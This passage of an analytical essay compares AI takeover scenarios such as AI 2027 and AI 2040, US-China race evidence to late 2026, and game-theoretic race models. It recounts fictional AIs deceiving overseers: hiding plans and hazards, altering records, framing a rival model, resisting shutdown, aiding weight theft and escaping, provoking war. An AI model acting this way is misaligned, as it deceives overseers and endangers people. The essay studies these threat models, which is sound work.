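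*AI 2027* does not recommend relying on such a short delay. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes *AI 2040*, a later plan from the same group, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, force more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. The plan would add more than a decade, whereas the scenario needed about three months.

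### Which steps have research behind them

Kokotajlo's group published five research supplements with the scenario, on timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals, computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) that these turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate.

The timelines supplement forecasts when AI will match the best human programmers while working much faster and at lower cost. It builds on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. The takeoff supplement argues that going from that level of programming ability to superintelligence could plausibly take about a year. The authors' views did not originate in either supplement. One author explained in a comment on *AI 2027* that they had formed their opinions and mostly finished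 writing before METR published its well-known chart. The forecasts have held up fairly well on speed so far. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that progress was about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

The takeoff forecast matters most at the branch point, because it supports the claim that two months is a long time. If takeoff is several times slower, a possibility the forecast allows for, a pause gives up much less of the advantage over China, and the argument for continuing because of China is much weaker. The security supplement is relevant to the size of the lead, because the theft of an earlier model has helped DeepCent stay close. The compute supplement helps explain why DeepCent is still behind. The goals supplement offers a range of possibilities and reports no consensus in the literature, so it makes misalignment plausible without establishing the version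 in the story.

None of AI 2027's five supplements is about how a company or a government would decide. The site's summary cites them for its claims about timelines, takeoff, goals and security, but not for its claim that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety. The committee, the CEO's compromise and the 6–4 vote are based on the authors' judgement, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

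## How other scenarios combine a race with misalignment

In *AI 2027*, a committee keeps running a model suspected of misalignment, largely because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Other scenarios differ in the rivals, the evidence or the decision, and the race matters much more in some than in others.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an early scenario, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), on Cold Takes. In it, companies gradually hand the economy over to AI systems they cannot check. Leopold Aschenbrenner sets out two possible courses for a race with China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), and Yudkowsky and Soares published the Sable story the same year. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete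 for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project reruns *AI 2027* with three leading American companies instead of one. *AI 2040* compares five options for an American president in 2029, and the default, Plan D, is to keep racing.

| Narrative | Who races, and how close they are | Warning sign | Why people carry on | When they lose control | Role of the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's story in Cold Takes | AI companies and countries; no stated lead | Faked data, thefts, AI systems that collude | Fear of rivals, and a falling number of incidents | Gradually, with no clear date | Aggravating; close to necessary for the refusal to regulate |
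| Aschenbrenner's chapter in Situational Awareness | The US and its allies against China; two months or two years | None specified | Fear of China's progress | While AI is rapidly improving AI, if the lead is short | Close to necessary, but winning is also the remedy |
| Clymer's two-year takeover | The US and China | Reasoning that people cannot read | The model is very useful | After the model takes over its developer's research | Aggravating, mainly at the end |
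| The Sable story | Rival companies, in the background | None that stops the company in time | Nobody faces a clear choice | Soon after one long run | Sets the date |
| Three-company story by the AI Futures Project | Three US companies a month apart; China over six months behind | Four hospital deaths, then a leaked memo | They don't: the President orders a shutdown | When Chinese hackers steal the model | Harmful abroad, partly helpful at home |
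| *AI 2040*, Plan D | US companies, and the US against China; a small lead | Repeated alarming incidents | Fear that China would overtake the US | As AI becomes superintelligent, around 2030 | Decisive in many cases but not all |

### When removing the race changes the ending

Whether a model ends up aligned under the removal test depends on three lengths of time: N, the time a developer needs to align its model; R, the time it allows itself while racing; and W, the time it would allow itself without rivals. The race determines the outcome only if R is shorter than N and W is at least as long as N. Otherwise the developer gets the same result with or without rivals, and the race can only make a failure come sooner.

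This leaves out much of what safety work needs, including computing power, good ideas and someone who can tell whether a solution works. But it explains why writers who agree that a race is dangerous can disagree about how much the race contributes. They assume different values of N, and sometimes of W.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that N is very large. In their story, a company called Galvanic gives its new model, Sable, an enormous amount of computing power for a long run on hard mathematical problems. During the run, Sable forms plans and hides them from the company. Without competitors, Galvanic would still have trained Sable by the same methods and been unable to see its goals. The race affects when this happens. It also matters outside the story, because Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international halt, and governments that are racing find it harder to agree to one.

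Clymer's story gives the rivalry a larger part, but mostly after the model has turned against people. The company OpenEye builds a model, U3, that thinks in a form its developers cannot read and takes over much of their research. U3 provokes a war between the United States and China to keep both governments occupied, and releases biological weapons. Without the hostility between the two countries, U3 would have the same goals and access to OpenEye's computers, but would need another way to distract people who might stop it.

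### Karnofsky's debate between A and B

Karnofsky assumes that very powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's. His story starts with modest systems that answer customers' questions. When they give false or offensive answers, companies train them not to, and complaints become rarer. Later systems do scientific research and manage money, and some of them fake data or break into bank accounts. Companies respond with the same kind of training. Incidents become rarer again, but the systems have learned to avoid misconduct that people are likely to discover.

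The decision to continue is presented as an invented debate between A, who wants to build a much larger model, and B, who is worried. A first warns that competitors will get to market before them. When B raises the possibility of AI defeating humanity, A shows a chart in which incidents become rarer as models grow and have now almost disappeared. B answers that the systems may have become better at hiding them. A then says that if their company stops, a less cautious one will go ahead, and that if the government regulates every company, other countries will catch up. B asks for better protection against foreign spies, and A refuses because it would take too much time. Finally, B asks for a larger share of the budget and staff for safety research, and A refuses again because the company has to stay ahead.

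Without rivals, A would lose most of these arguments. Its refusal to spend time on security makes little sense even with rivals, since a theft would help the competitors A fears. A company with no competitors could still look at the chart, conclude that its training worked and sell the larger model to customers who wanted it. So the race isn't necessary for the misalignment or for A's confidence, though A would find it much harder to argue against regulation without the race.

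Karnofsky calls each project's need to stay ahead "a big driver" of the catastrophe. He proposes safety standards that governments enforce evenly, so that no company loses by being careful. He also hopes that a careful company will have a lead of several months, so that it could put its money and its best AI systems into safety research and publish the results. He admits that being careful and having such a lead are almost contradictory, because a company that spends heavily on caution will find it hard to get that far ahead.

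The warnings in the story get worse. AI systems at a bank disable its security so that other AI systems can rob it. A party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AIs have bribed or manipulated most of the party's members. Many people call for a halt, but opponents describe the incidents as anomalies and say their country must keep its lead. By then, ending the race might not help. Each time investigators work out what went wrong with one system, developers have already replaced it with a better one.

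Karnofsky says the details of his scenario are very unlikely to match the future, and that his argument for worrying about misalignment is far from conclusive. He thinks that even if ordinary training produces obedient AI, a race could still cause other disasters, such as the spread of weapons that nobody can defend against.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Aschenbrenner also thinks a close race is extremely dangerous, but he concludes that the United States should extend its lead. He expects that with a two-month lead, it would have no margin for safety and would rush through the period when AI rapidly improves itself. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months at a critical moment or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return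 for accepting safety rules.

According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aschenbrenner considers alignment difficult but probably achievable with a lot of resources. In the terms above, he puts N between two months and two years, the range in which competition from rivals decides the outcome. If China had no AI programme, the United States could take the time it needed, so in his account a close race is nearly a necessary cause of disaster.

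But he doesn't think anyone can remove the race. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He contrasts this with the nuclear reductions of the 1980s, when each side kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building more.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the leader being willing to slow down, but the belief that makes a lead valuable also makes people reluctant to give it up. If a few months can decide who dominates the world, giving up six will look reckless to many officials even when they have twenty-four. Kokotajlo once asked about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, an article on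 the Hungarian news site Qubit, reports that the typical answer was about three months, with a third of it given up. A show of hands is weak evidence, and the question was about rival companies, not China. Still, one month of extra caution is much closer to the case Aschenbrenner fears than to the one he hopes for.

### Three American companies

The story of three American companies was meant to change two things about *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two strong domestic competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both about a month behind. The misaligned model, Agent-4, resists when the authorities try to shut it down.

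The three companies compete for customers as well as research progress. Some executives want more time to fix their models, but they are overruled by others who argue that the first company to market will win the revenue and investment needed for more computing power. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, the model removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four patients in intensive care die of overdoses. The company's logs show that the model had identified the danger and didn't tell the engineers.

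Unlike the incidents in Karnofsky's story, this one leads to action. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. Congress requires companies to hand over their most advanced models for national security tests and approves $1.5 billion for safety research. But NeuroMorph then uses its retrained model internally because OpenBrain is pulling ahead, even though it can't rule out that the model has only learned to misbehave more subtly.

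In October 2027, someone leaks the memo about Agent-4, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 is aligned and concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House decides it can't keep running a model that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

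By then, Agent-4, which handles much of OpenBrain's security, has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy allies itself with China's own misaligned model, escapes from its new owners and releases itself on the internet. More than a dozen governments start using it because they fear American domination. Iran bombs an American company's data centre, and Russia and China threaten nuclear retaliation. The two misaligned models put their chance of a successful takeover at only about 10%, so they bargain with Elara-3 instead. Under the deal, humanity keeps the Earth but gives up three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

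The removal test gives different results for the two races. Without the race against China, Agent-4 would lose its thieves, its ally and much of the fear that makes governments adopt it. Without the race among American companies, the outcome might well be worse, because there would be no Elara-3 to test Agent-4, replace it and bargain with it. OpenBrain would also be no more careful without American rivals. It devotes only 3% of its computing power to safety in this story, and the main author gave little weight to race pressure because the company in *AI 2027* devotes equally little. W is then hardly longer than R. Having several companies also makes it more likely both that at least one succeeds at alignment and that at least one fails.

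The story is a poor test of how much those extra companies help, however, because its main author also changed other assumptions. Alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, and the American government is somewhat more competent. He says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Kokotajlo found the quick treaty a little too optimistic, though he said such things happen quite often in his group's exercises.

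### Five plans in AI 2040

*AI 2040* forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do nothing decisive. It sets out alternative plans rather than following that path to its end. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces estimates for each plan by Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2040*, assuming that the United States attempts it from early 2029. "Takeoff" here means the time between the first AI that fully automates programming and the first that could take over the world.

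| Plan | What the United States does | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| C+ | The government also regulates American companies | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI to gain more time | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
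| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each can verify | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| S | Halts progress for at least a few years | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated separately |

In Lifland's estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A cuts the chance of a takeover from 75% to 28%. If Plan A causes no takeovers that Plan D would have avoided, it prevents about three-fifths of the takeovers expected under Plan D. That share probably overstates the effect of ending the race, because Plan A also makes nearly all AI research public and stops AI at the level of top human experts until people can trust it.

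Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, but its chance of success is 15 points higher. Most of that gain must come from how the leading company uses its resources, since under Plan D it might devote as little as 1% of them to safety. A company that already has a small lead can devote more to safety despite its rivals. Lifland says he is very much not confident in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

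In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that a few months are probably not enough to solve alignment, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, might solve it in a few years. He thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but expects the present race not to leave enough. Even under Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

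The weaker plans fail in ways that show why it is hard for a country to slow down alone. Under Plan C, the United States tries to make a deal with China but refuses to admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres, and the talks fail. The leading company pauses reluctantly and competitors catch up. The companies then persuade the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still beat China, and rapid AI research resumes. Plan B allows more time, but both countries move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure to choose between handing decisions to AI and escalating towards war.

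Even if Plan A works, it only pauses the race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that inspectors might locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and a government could use the rest in secret. *Introducing Plan A* gives an estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to become decisive. Agreements between rivals also tend to collapse, and better chips will eventually make dangerous AI easier to train. The two countries therefore have perhaps ten or twenty years to solve alignment before they are racing again, although threats against each other's data centres would discourage them.

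### Where the stories contradict one another

The scenarios contradict each other most clearly on how the American government acts. In one ending of *AI 2027*, officials and executives vote to keep Agent-4 because they are afraid of China. In the three-company story, the President shuts the same model down on evidence that experts consider ambiguous. His advisers also worry about losing to China, but they believe it is far behind, and Elara-3 is available to continue the work. Shutting down a suspect model is a much smaller setback when the country has another one, so American governments with the same attitude to risk might behave differently in the two situations.

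The stories also disagree about whether an order to shut down a model would work. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 stops running without resisting. Kokotajlo now considers this a flaw because he thinks such a model would probably find a way to resist. If he is right, the October vote matters less than it seems to, since the model could have prepared its escape before a majority voted to slow down. Restricting its access to OpenBrain's security systems earlier in the year might have helped more than winning the vote.

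Karnofsky and the AI Futures Project expect different reactions to visible harm. In the AI Futures Project's three-company story, four hospital deaths change American law. In Karnofsky's story, development continues despite the bank theft and the takeover of a small country. One reader of the three-company story thought that people would soon forget four deaths and that it might take about ten thousand to change the law. Timing may explain some of the difference between the stories. The hospital deaths happen while companies can still withdraw a product at a modest cost, whereas Karnofsky's worst incidents happen when much of the economy already depends on AI.

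Aschenbrenner and *AI 2040* disagree about whether China would accept a deal and keep it. Aschenbrenner thinks a country would be too tempted to cheat, since a secret project could win within months. According to Alexander, *AI 2040* takes the opposite view, because China would be losing the race when the offer came, so an enforced tie would suit it, and inspections would leave any secret project with too few chips to win quickly. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many chips a government could hide and how fast it could make progress with them. If a hidden project needs ten years to win, the two governments can stop the race for long enough to matter, but if it needs only a few months, Aschenbrenner's advice to get ahead and stay there looks much stronger.

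## Whether the United States and China are in a close race

In *AI 2027*, the committee votes as it does because it fears a close Chinese rival, so the scenario needs a believable account of how China gets close and stays close. Readers can now compare that account with events up to early December 2026.

### How China catches up in the scenario

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. It smuggles in banned Taiwanese chips, buys older ones and makes its own, which are about three years behind the best. DeepCent, China's leading AI company, is six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leader has long preferred manufacturing to software, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him to commit to AI. He orders companies to share their research, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent.

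The merger does not close the gap. By August 2027, China's share of computing power has fallen to 10%, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies. Centralisation lets DeepCent use nearly all of China's share, but that is only about half of what OpenBrain has.

China closes the gap by stealing a model's weights. Chinese intelligence expects only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security, so it passes up Agent-1 and waits for a better model. In February 2027 it takes Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Someone with an administrator's access lets the attackers into about 25 servers, and each server sends out roughly 4% of the three-terabyte weights file. The operation takes less than two hours, and an AI monitor notices the transfer too late to stop it.

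Stealing a model brings the thief to where the leader was on the day of the theft. After that, the gap depends on how fast each side moves. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. It is only two months behind in August, partly because a spy has been sending OpenBrain's research secrets to Beijing. After the US government catches the spy by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

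If OpenBrain had protected Agent-2, it would probably have gone into the October vote with a lead of six months or more, and the argument that a pause would hand the future to China would have been much weaker. OpenBrain's poor security therefore affects the vote as much as China's own research does. Russia also steals research secrets but gains little because it has no serious project of its own.

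### The gap in late 2026

The scenario assumed a six-month gap in mid-2026, and two estimates from that year are close to it. In May, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber tasks at four to seven months. The scenario's two-month gap comes in 2027 and depends on the theft.

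Neither estimate directly measures the gap between the two countries. Epoch's figure compares open models with the best models of any kind, so it indicates China's position only if the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest Chinese models are open. A Chinese company that kept its best model private would be further ahead than the figure implies. The British figure covers only one skill. Rendall and colleagues also describe current assessments of AI capabilities in general as imprecise and often off target.

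Such estimates of the gap give the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* wants to know how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level. The two figures are equal only if both sides move at the same speed. A developer that is four months behind on the first measure and works at half the leader's pace would need eight months to reach the leader's current level.

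China seems to be much further behind in chips than in models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's export controls and gave no measurement, but the gap he described is at least as long as the scenario's estimate of three years.

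The low orders may be a sign that China cares more about long-term independence from American suppliers than about speed, since a government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would presumably buy every H200 it could get. They may also mean that Chinese companies get good chips in other ways, such as renting them in other countries' data centres. China's share of the world's computing power therefore depends on whether one counts chips by location or by user. The US Commerce Department restricted such remote access on 16 November.

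A country can have far fewer chips than its rival but only slightly weaker models, because following takes fewer resources than leading. The follower knows which methods worked and runs fewer failed experiments. This advantage may not last. In *AI 2027*, once AI systems do most of the research, progress is limited by the computing power available for experiments, and the country with fewer chips falls behind faster. A four-month lag in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the lag will still be four months when it would matter most.

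### Released models and secret ones

All of these comparisons use models that people outside the company can test, but the race in the scenarios is between models that companies use internally. The gap between internal models can differ a lot from the gap between released ones. It equals the gap between released models, plus the time the American company holds its model back before release, minus the time the Chinese company does.

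Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches one an American company released four months earlier. If the American company had used its model internally for five months before release and the Chinese company for one, the real gap is eight months. If the American company had held its model for one month and the Chinese company for three, the real gap is two months, the same gap that worries the Oversight Committee in "AI 2027".

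The scenario shows how public models can mislead observers about the race. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, so until July 2027 its best public model belongs to the Agent-1 generation. If a Chinese company had released an equally good model in June, the two countries would have looked level, even though OpenBrain had been using Agent-3 for about three months.

American officials can ask their own companies what models they have, but they depend on spies and guesswork for China's. Officials who must plan for the worst will tend to assume that China has secret models better than its public ones. The first link requires only that the leader believes its rival is close, so uncertainty about secret models can produce the pressure of a close race even when the race isn't close.

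### What China is trying to achieve

China could be four months behind the United States in AI without racing it. In the scenarios, a race requires China to want superintelligence and to adjust its speed to the American pace, and China specialists dispute that China does.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear, from its public statements and behavior, to be racing the United States to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese policy documents partly support this conclusion. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories, hospitals and schools can be content with models that are good and cheap.

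There is evidence on the other side. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The armed forces also have reasons to move quickly. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

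This evidence is inconclusive. Faster military decisions don't require superintelligence, and a goal of leading in AI can mean leading in its use. Public documents are also poor evidence about a secret programme, since a government would have good reason to leave it out. *AI 2027* agrees with the sceptics about China's starting position, as its Chinese leader distrusts software companies and is late to take AGI seriously. They disagree about whether and when he changes his mind. In the scenario he does so in mid-2026, but in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign of this.

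China's goal matters most for what would happen if the United States slowed down. If China wants widespread industrial use and is content to follow, a pause would shrink the American lead but would be unlikely to give China a decisive advantage. If China is trying to reach superintelligence first, the less worried researchers in the scenario have a much stronger argument. The committee cannot tell which of these is true from the length of the gap alone.

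### The talks that began in September

Unlike the governments in the scenarios, the United States and China are talking about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's announcement that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

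Bessent described the plan in a speech before Trump's next meeting with Xi. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes him directly, the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other quickly of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes no military commitment, but reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. VOA notes that none of the written statements after the talks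 included the military agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

By early December, the talks had produced a dialogue, plans for a warning channel and a spoken understanding about military decisions. None of these slows the development of AI. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new limits on remote access to chips, which came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump has rejected any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. A treaty with inspections, like the one in the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, would require both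 governments to accept far more than they have so far.

The warning channel could still matter in a case like Agent-4's. If each government could tell the other that a model was behaving suspiciously, a pause by one might look less like an opportunity to the other. But a warning also reveals that the sender's best model may be unusable, so a government that fears losing its lead would hesitate to send one. The two militaries have made slow progress even on preventing accidents, a more familiar problem. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes an unfinished memorandum on the subject, held back by disagreements within the American administration.

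### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that describing AI as a race for strategic advantage is dangerous even if no race exists, because it creates insecurity, makes cooperation harder and may start the race it describes. If American officials say that the winner will dominate the world, and restrict China's access to chips for that reason, Chinese leaders may conclude that they must not lose, and so invest more. American officials can then cite that investment as evidence that they were right about the race.

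Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). There are many American examples. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has privileged information and an interest in policies that favour it. Some of those who repeat the story probably believe it. Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States has not always acted as if it believed the story, since it loosened its export controls to let H200 chips go to China.

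Chinese companies are trying to make their own chips in response to American export controls, which fits the idea that American policy changes Chinese behaviour. But the controls would hurt those companies whatever speeches accompanied them, and making chips at home is useful for industry as well as for a race. China also set its goal of leading in AI seven years before the Manhattan Project recommendation, so the goal is older than the recent American alarm. If powerful AI does offer a military advantage, both governments might notice it without anyone's rhetoric. In *AI 2027*, the growing importance of AI persuades the Chinese leader, and no American speech plays a part.

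Scenarios may contribute to race talk in a smaller way. *AI 2027* includes spies, a stolen model and a rival two months behind, and officials may remember such vivid details longer than the authors' warnings about uncertainty. The authors say they aim to predict and do not recommend the race they describe. This answers the charge that they want a race, but a forecast of what governments will do can still influence what they do.

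The plot of *AI 2027* is a better defence. An official who reads the scenario as a case for racing has to overlook both the extinction that racing leads to and China's rejected overtures about an arms control treaty. The group's later plan, *AI 2040*, recommends a deal with China.

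## Models of how a narrow lead affects safety effort

A close Chinese rival matters in the scenarios because a narrow lead is supposed to reduce safety work. Several researchers have modeled this link with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. A narrow lead reduces safety in most of their models, but the conditions differ, and in one model the laggard behaves more safely once it has caught up.

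### How much safety a lead buys

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

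Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win with an AI that works with probability s − Δ, so that is its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when

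s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. If it chose a higher level, the follower would cut corners and win, while a lower level would increase the risk of disaster for no gain, since the leader already wins at Δ/e.

With e = 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.75, and any lead of 0.8 or more gives full safety. In the first case, the follower does equally well by overtaking or accepting defeat. Overtaking would mean winning with a safety level of 0.05, for an expected payoff of 0.05, and accepting defeat would give it 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

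In this formula, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, so whether a lead in months is long or short depends on how many months full precautions would take. If they took a year, the two-month lead in *AI 2027* would count as 0.17 and, with e = 0.8, would give a safety level of only 0.21. If they took three months, roughly the time OpenBrain needs in the slowdown ending, the same lead would give a safety level of 0.83.

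The formula also implies that two equally capable teams take no precautions at all, although disaster is then certain and each would have been better off losing to a careful rival. The highest score always wins, so when teams are equally capable, even the smallest cut in safety gives one an advantage.

### Information and the number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less about one another. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, the equilibrium safety levels (never above 1) are

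- μ/(2e) if neither team knows any capability, including its own
- x/(1 + e) if each team knows only its own capability, x
- Δ/e for the leader if both capabilities are public.

Averaging over all possible capabilities, with e = 0.8, gives these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Skill matters little (μ = 0.6) | Skill matters a lot (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 78% | 27% |
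| Both capabilities | 75% | 35% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams know neither capability, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. Public knowledge can be more or less dangerous than private knowledge. When a team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the two are close, which is more common than both being weak when μ is large.

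More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With public capabilities, μ = 0.6 and e = 0.8, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 88%, because the gap between the best two is likely to be smaller. But when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be a weak team that takes risks.

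### When luck helps decide the winner

In real research, the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' scores (capability minus safety), the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the winner is random. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the leader's safety returns to Δ/e.

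Luck changes the result for a level race. If two states are equally capable and know it, their payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(m·e), capped at 1. With e = 0.8, both are fully safe when m is 2.5 or less, but they choose 0.5 at m = 5 and 0.1 at m = 25. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 2.5 and a 99% chance at m = 25. A narrow lead is therefore dangerous mainly when small advantages reliably decide the race, because otherwise cutting corners adds a lot of risk for a small improvement in the odds of winning.

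Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when researchers know how to build the technology and low while they are still working that out. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States then raised its spending sharply. On this view, an AI race would become more dangerous once developers agreed on how to reach superintelligence, even if their leads stayed the same.

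Decisiveness also determines whether rivals should reveal their progress. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of each side's progress is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. Disclosure can let states relax if it shows they are far apart, but it may make them race harder if it shows they are close. This complicates the case for a channel between Washington and Beijing that would reveal how advanced each side's models are.

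Secrecy has its own danger, which the paper illustrates with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built quickly in response, and by 1961, when it learned the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows a government speeding up because of a lead that didn't exist, but it is weaker evidence about safety because it concerns how many missiles the United States built, not how carefully it built them.

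In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect everyone's risk, as they would if a trailing company could release a dangerous AI of its own. Each state then gets less benefit from its own caution and puts less effort into it. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.8, and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, the states choose safety levels 40% lower than in the basic model, unless the cap of 1 on safety applies.

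### When catching up makes a race safer

A laggard may be more dangerous just before it catches up than afterwards, according to a model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) in which two states learn over time. In each period, a state can wait or use the technology before fully understanding it. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is less than 1.

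The laggard's choice follows from these payoffs. Suppose that an early launch causes a disaster with probability d and achieves nothing with probability f, and that waiting another turn has an expected cost of v. If the race is still open after whatever the leader has done, the laggard launches when
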